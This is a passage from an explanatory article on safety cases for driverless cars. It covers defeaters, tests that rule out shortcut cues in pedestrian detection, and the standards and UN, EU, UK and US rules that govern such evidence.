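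Shared software also lets one good correction fix every car, which is impossible with human drivers. But the correction has to address the cause of the failure. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could see in the logs what had gone wrong and check the new software against the same data. After the school-bus recall, violations continued, and a year later NHTSA was still asking what had caused them. Evidence about why a car made a decision is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about outcomes.

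A good crash record can justify letting a fleet keep driving where it already drives, with its current software. It can justify a software update or a move to a new kind of road only if there is also some reason to think the car will make decisions in the same way after the change. Waymo describes its crash figures as a check after the fact, and uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

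## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have needed safety cases for decades. A case for a driverless car has to combine experiments, proofs and road records, because each leaves uncertainties that only the others can resolve.

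### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the car yields to pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is what people have observed or proved. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually splits the claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proof, for example that the brakes are in good condition. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, for example that all the pedestrians in the tests were adults.

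Engineers often draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. John Rushby of SRI, an American research institute, argues that people should judge the evidence and the reasoning by different standards. Deciding whether the evidence supports the smallest claims takes judgement about what we can know of the world. The steps from smaller claims to larger ones should be simple logic, so that if all the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true.

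Suppose a company argues that its car stops for pedestrians, because it detects them in daylight and stops for everyone it detects. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the car also drives at night. More daylight tests would not fix this flaw in the argument, because they provide no evidence about detection at night.

Formal proof is one item of evidence in such a case. According to Rushby, a proof establishes that one formal model is consistent with another, typically a model of the program with a model of its specification. Suppose engineers have proved that a car's planner brakes whenever it believes the path is blocked. The case would still have to establish that

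- the program in the car behaves like the model in the proof
- the formula expresses what people mean by yielding
- the version on the road is the version that the engineers checked
- the checking software itself is sound
- the perception module reports a blocked path when a pedestrian is in the way.

The last of these needs experiments. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) doubt that proofs will ever cover it, because some vision networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. They expect more from proofs about planning. They also hold that local robustness, which most proofs about networks establish, is no evidence that the whole system is robust.

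### The search for defeaters

The people who write a safety case usually want to reach its conclusion. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London designed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this bias. Reviewers can attach doubts, called defeaters, to any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument, and the team has to investigate each one. The team can refute the defeater, change the system or the claim, or explain why the remaining doubt is small enough to accept. The defeaters stay in the case, so later readers can see which doubts the team considered and how it answered them.

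Suppose a car braked in 100 recordings with a pedestrian, and drove on in 94 of them after testers had edited her out. The team offers this as evidence that the car was braking for her. A reviewer might raise these defeaters:

| Defeater | How the team could investigate it |
|---|---|
| The editing also blurred the crossing markings, and the car was braking for those | Repeat the test in a simulator, where only the pedestrian changes |
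| The network changes its decision after almost any edit | Remove a parked car instead |
| All the pedestrians were adults | Repeat the test with children |
| The company has retrained the network since the test | Repeat the test on the current version |

If the car brakes later for children, the defeater stands. The company then has to improve the car or limit its claim to adults, and a claim limited to adults would not support using the car near a school.

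Assurance 2.0 requires the justification in a finished case to be indefeasible, a standard from philosophy meaning that no further information would overturn it. Nobody can know that about a car in city traffic, so in practice the team has to judge that it has dealt with every credible defeater, or reason the justification might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its denial. Correct stops behind other cars are weak evidence that a car reasons robustly, because a car relying on a shortcut could make the same stops.

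### The car at the crossing

A usable claim about the crossing has to state its conditions. One such claim is that in this city, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, the car yields to a pedestrian at a crossing because it detects her. The word "because" makes this a claim about what the car would do if she, or the cues that usually accompany her, were absent.

There are at least four rival explanations for the car's stops. The car may be responding to brake lights ahead or to the crossing markings. It may have learned that a falling speed usually keeps falling, which would lead it to complete any braking that has begun. Or it may be stopping because its map or training data indicates that cars usually stop at this location.

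Suppose the car has stopped correctly on 1,000 ordinary approaches, its stated reason is always the pedestrian, and a probe can detect her presence from the network's activations. These results rule out none of the four rival explanations, because a car that relies on a cue could produce all of them.

To rule out a rival explanation, testers need both a scene with the cue but no pedestrian and a scene with the pedestrian but no cue. One scene isn't enough because a car that brakes only when it detects both a pedestrian and brake lights will correctly drive on when there are only brake lights, but will fail to brake for a pedestrian without them.

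| Rival explanation | Tests that rule it out | What stays open | What would defeat the claim after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights ahead | Drives on when a distant car brakes and the crossing is empty; stops for a pedestrian with no car ahead | Pedestrians who are hard to see, where the car may still need the brake lights | The new version stops later, or less often, for the lone pedestrian |
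| Crossing markings | Drives past an empty crossing; stops for a pedestrian after testers erase the markings | Crossings that look different in another country | The new version misses pedestrians where the markings are worn |
| Its own falling speed | Ignores a false reading of gentle braking on an empty road; stops when it approaches at a steady speed | Stop-and-go traffic, where speed falls for many reasons | The planner now receives a longer record of the car's motion, and the false reading makes it brake |
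| Remembered location | Drives past a familiar crossing when it is empty; stops in an identical scene at a new location | Crossings that roadworks have moved | A new map changes where the car stops, with the same pedestrians present |

Two cues, such as brake lights and markings, might also stop the car together when neither would alone. With four cues and a pedestrian, each present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 scenes. Testing 300 random variations of a scene without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the car's failure rate in that scene is below 1%. Doing this for all 32 scenes takes 9,600 runs, which is practical in a simulator but not on a track.

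These tests show how the car behaves, but the claim also includes that it detects the pedestrian. Rushby proposes testing detection separately. Testers use a simulated world, where they know everyone's position, and compare that world with the model the car builds from its sensors. They then obscure things such as lane markings until the two no longer match. This is easiest when the car has a separate perception module. An end-to-end network may have no such model to inspect, in which case testers have to use probes and activation patching instead.

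The crash record and track runs with a dummy then help to check these results outside the simulator, which matters because several items of evidence may share one weakness. If the simulator draws pedestrians too clearly, the 9,600 runs and the comparison of world models will both be too favourable. Bloomfield and colleagues want engineers to measure how often different components fail together, rather than assume that they fail independently, and the same caution applies to tests.

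### When the software changes

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assured Autonomy* that an assurance argument holds only in its intended context. They want each case to state what it does and doesn't guarantee, and to change with the context.

Rushby's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a small design change can invalidate an assurance argument. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed its nose down in certain rare manoeuvres. Boeing originally designed it to act only when both the g-force and the angle at which the air met the wing were extreme. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition so that MCAS would act in milder manoeuvres. This removed the basis for any argument that relied on the two measurements agreeing. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger MCAS in routine flight, which seems to have happened before both fatal crashes. As far as Rushby knows, the software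 met its requirements.

A driverless car's software changes far more often than an airliner's. If a company retrains the perception network and leaves the planner alone, a proof about the planner still holds, provided the network's outputs mean the same as before. The results of D'Amour and colleagues imply that the earlier perception experiments do not carry over to the retrained network, so the company has to rerun the tests in the table.

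### What the standards ask for

Five published documents tell developers how to build such a case, or parts of one.

| Document | What it covers | Where evidence about shortcuts belongs |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (2020) | A safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | In the arguments about machine learning; the developer chooses the tests |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | In the search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour |
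| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | In the requirements for the data and the trained model |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and testing of a whole automated driving system | In the evidence that the complete system is safe |
| AMLAS (2021) | A safety argument for one machine-learned component | In the stages on data and on verifying the model |

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, lists many topics that a safety case has to address and requires independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark. ISO 21448 matches the problem of shortcuts most directly, because a car that responds only to brake lights is doing exactly what it learned to do. In the standard's terms, a pedestrian appearing when there is no car ahead to brake is a triggering condition.

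AMLAS, from the University of York, covers the learned component in the most detail. Its stages run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to installing it in the larger system, with an argument pattern for each. AMLAS requires the data to be complete and balanced as well as accurate, so a developer following it would have to ask whether the recordings include enough pedestrians with no car ahead.

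None of the five prescribes the pairs of tests in the crossing table. A developer could follow any of them without ever editing a pedestrian out of an image, although an assessor would have good grounds to object to the omission.

### What the law asks for

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

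Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The Korea Herald puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections by the end of January 2027 would stop it.

The rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, monitoring of cars in use, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with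 pass marks.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found no numerical performance requirements in it. But the draft required the system to "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for driving. A car that stops for the brake lights of the car ahead without detecting the pedestrian arguably breaks this rule, even if it never hits anyone. The manufacturer chooses how to show that it complies, but authorities can demand extra tests. A well-informed authority could therefore require the test with no car ahead, which is otherwise optional.

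Regulators have noticed this gap. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a meeting in October 2026, Japan proposed considering special requirements for end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how they make decisions and to find causes after an accident. The United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment. A group that meets in The Hague in December has end-to-end systems and safety-case provisions on its agenda, but its draft amendments are not due until January 2029.

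The Netherlands has proposed that authorities regulate AI through manufacturers' management processes instead of technical requirements. One stated advantage is that updated models would not need new approval. That would save a lot of work, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that retraining can change what a network relies on, unless the processes require manufacturers to repeat the relevant experiments.

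| Authority | Main demands | Evidence about how decisions are reached |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | Possible within the safety case, but no set test |
| European Union | Performance tests, and documents showing no unreasonable risk | Documents on the design, but no set test |
| United Kingdom | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Mainly outcomes; inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents |
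| United States, federal | Crash reports; voluntary guidance | None required before deployment |
| California | Permits, a testing history, crash reports | None beyond the manufacturer's own account |

The European Union had its own regulation before the UN did. In it, the European Commission says it requires documents from the manufacturer as well as tests because these systems are complex. The British standard comes from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027.

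American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would give the regulator, NHTSA, more power over automated cars. NHTSA has also started to update its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, but the public can comment until July 2027. NHTSA does require crash reports, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requests approval to continue collecting them.

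California's 2018 rules for driverless cars require a company to describe where its cars can operate, summarise its testing and certify that it considers the cars safe. In 2025 the state proposed also requiring reports on events such as hard braking and cars getting stuck. Those reports would cover more kinds of outcome but would not show why a car braked.

### What companies publish

In 2023, Waymo published its method for building a safety case. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. Both documents show what kinds of claims the company makes and how they fit together. They don't include the full evidence, such as every test scenario, the failures and the defeaters that the company accepted. An outsider can therefore judge whether the argument is well structured, but not whether it is sound.

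Complete public assurance cases exist for research systems. Markus Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and released the software and data with it, so anyone can rerun the tests or add a defeater. But SMIRK runs only in a simulator, under deliberately simple conditions, so its case provides little evidence about its safety on a busy street.

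Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since test results can reveal a design to competitors and a list of known weaknesses could help someone attack the cars. These are reasons to show the full case in confidence to an independent assessor, and to publish the assessor's scope and findings. The scope matters because an audit of a safety management system examines whether the company has procedures and follows them, and it can be entirely favourable even if nobody has checked whether the car detects pedestrians.

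Even an assessor may not see everything. British officials have considered letting a supplier get a driving system approved separately from the car it will be installed in. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one drawback they list is that information might be withheld.

### Objections to safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it shared the general belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They produced a document that supported this belief and left over 40% of the hazards unresolved.

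Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave severely criticised that adviser for approving the work without proper scrutiny. Assessors need the time and expertise to disagree, and the freedom to do so without losing future business. Recording defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) also helps, because a case for a complex car with hardly any of them is suspicious.

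However, reviewers can record only the doubts that occur to them. Nobody had suspected the source tag on the horse photographs until Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heat maps. A search for defeaters should include methods that don't start from a suspicion, such as clustering heat maps or studying near misses.

Developers also choose most of the evidence. Rushby mentions a set of test scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while 5,287 were needed to cover the other half. A company could test only those 26, about 0.5% of the scenarios, and truthfully report that it had covered half of all pedestrian accidents. An assessor can reduce this problem by choosing some of the scenarios and keeping them secret until the test.

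Confidence in a case is also hard to quantify. If a claim depends on 20 independent smaller claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all 20 are true is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the smaller claims aren't independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Rushby avoids this multiplication by requiring each step of the reasoning to be free of known gaps, and expresses the remaining doubt as one probability that the system has no fault.

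He then combines that probability with experience, using results by Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Peter Bishop. Let *p* be the probability that the car doesn't have a particular fault, and *q* the chance that a car with the fault fails at any one crossing. After *m* crossings without a failure, the chance of another *n* without one is

(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^(*m*+*n*)) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*m*).

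Nobody knows *q*, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest chance of success. If *p* is 0.9, a car that has passed *m* crossings has at least a 93% chance of passing another 10*m*. If *p* is 0.5, the chance is at least 60%. Rushby considers this the best explanation of how assurance works, since experience alone would barely justify expecting the car to pass another *m*.

But most of the 93% comes from *p*. Someone who is 90% sure that the fault is absent should expect at least a 90% chance of success before the car has passed any crossings. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the judgement behind *p*, and a software change requires a new calculation. The formula also suits aircraft better than cars, because it assumes that a system without the fault never fails, and Rushby expects even acceptable self-driving cars to have some accidents.

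Companies can check that judgement by tracking safety indicators while the cars are in service. Some indicators count harm, such as injuries, while others give earlier warning by counting precursors, such as near misses. Research that the European Commission presented at the UN meeting in October tested several of these on American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

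Such an indicator measures danger but not its cause. To test the claim about the crossing, a company could track how often its car, when it brakes for a crossing, starts braking before its software has reported a pedestrian. Some of this early braking will be sensible, such as when the car in front is braking. But if the share rises after an update, the car may have begun to rely on one of the rival cues, and the company can investigate before a pedestrian steps out on an otherwise empty road.
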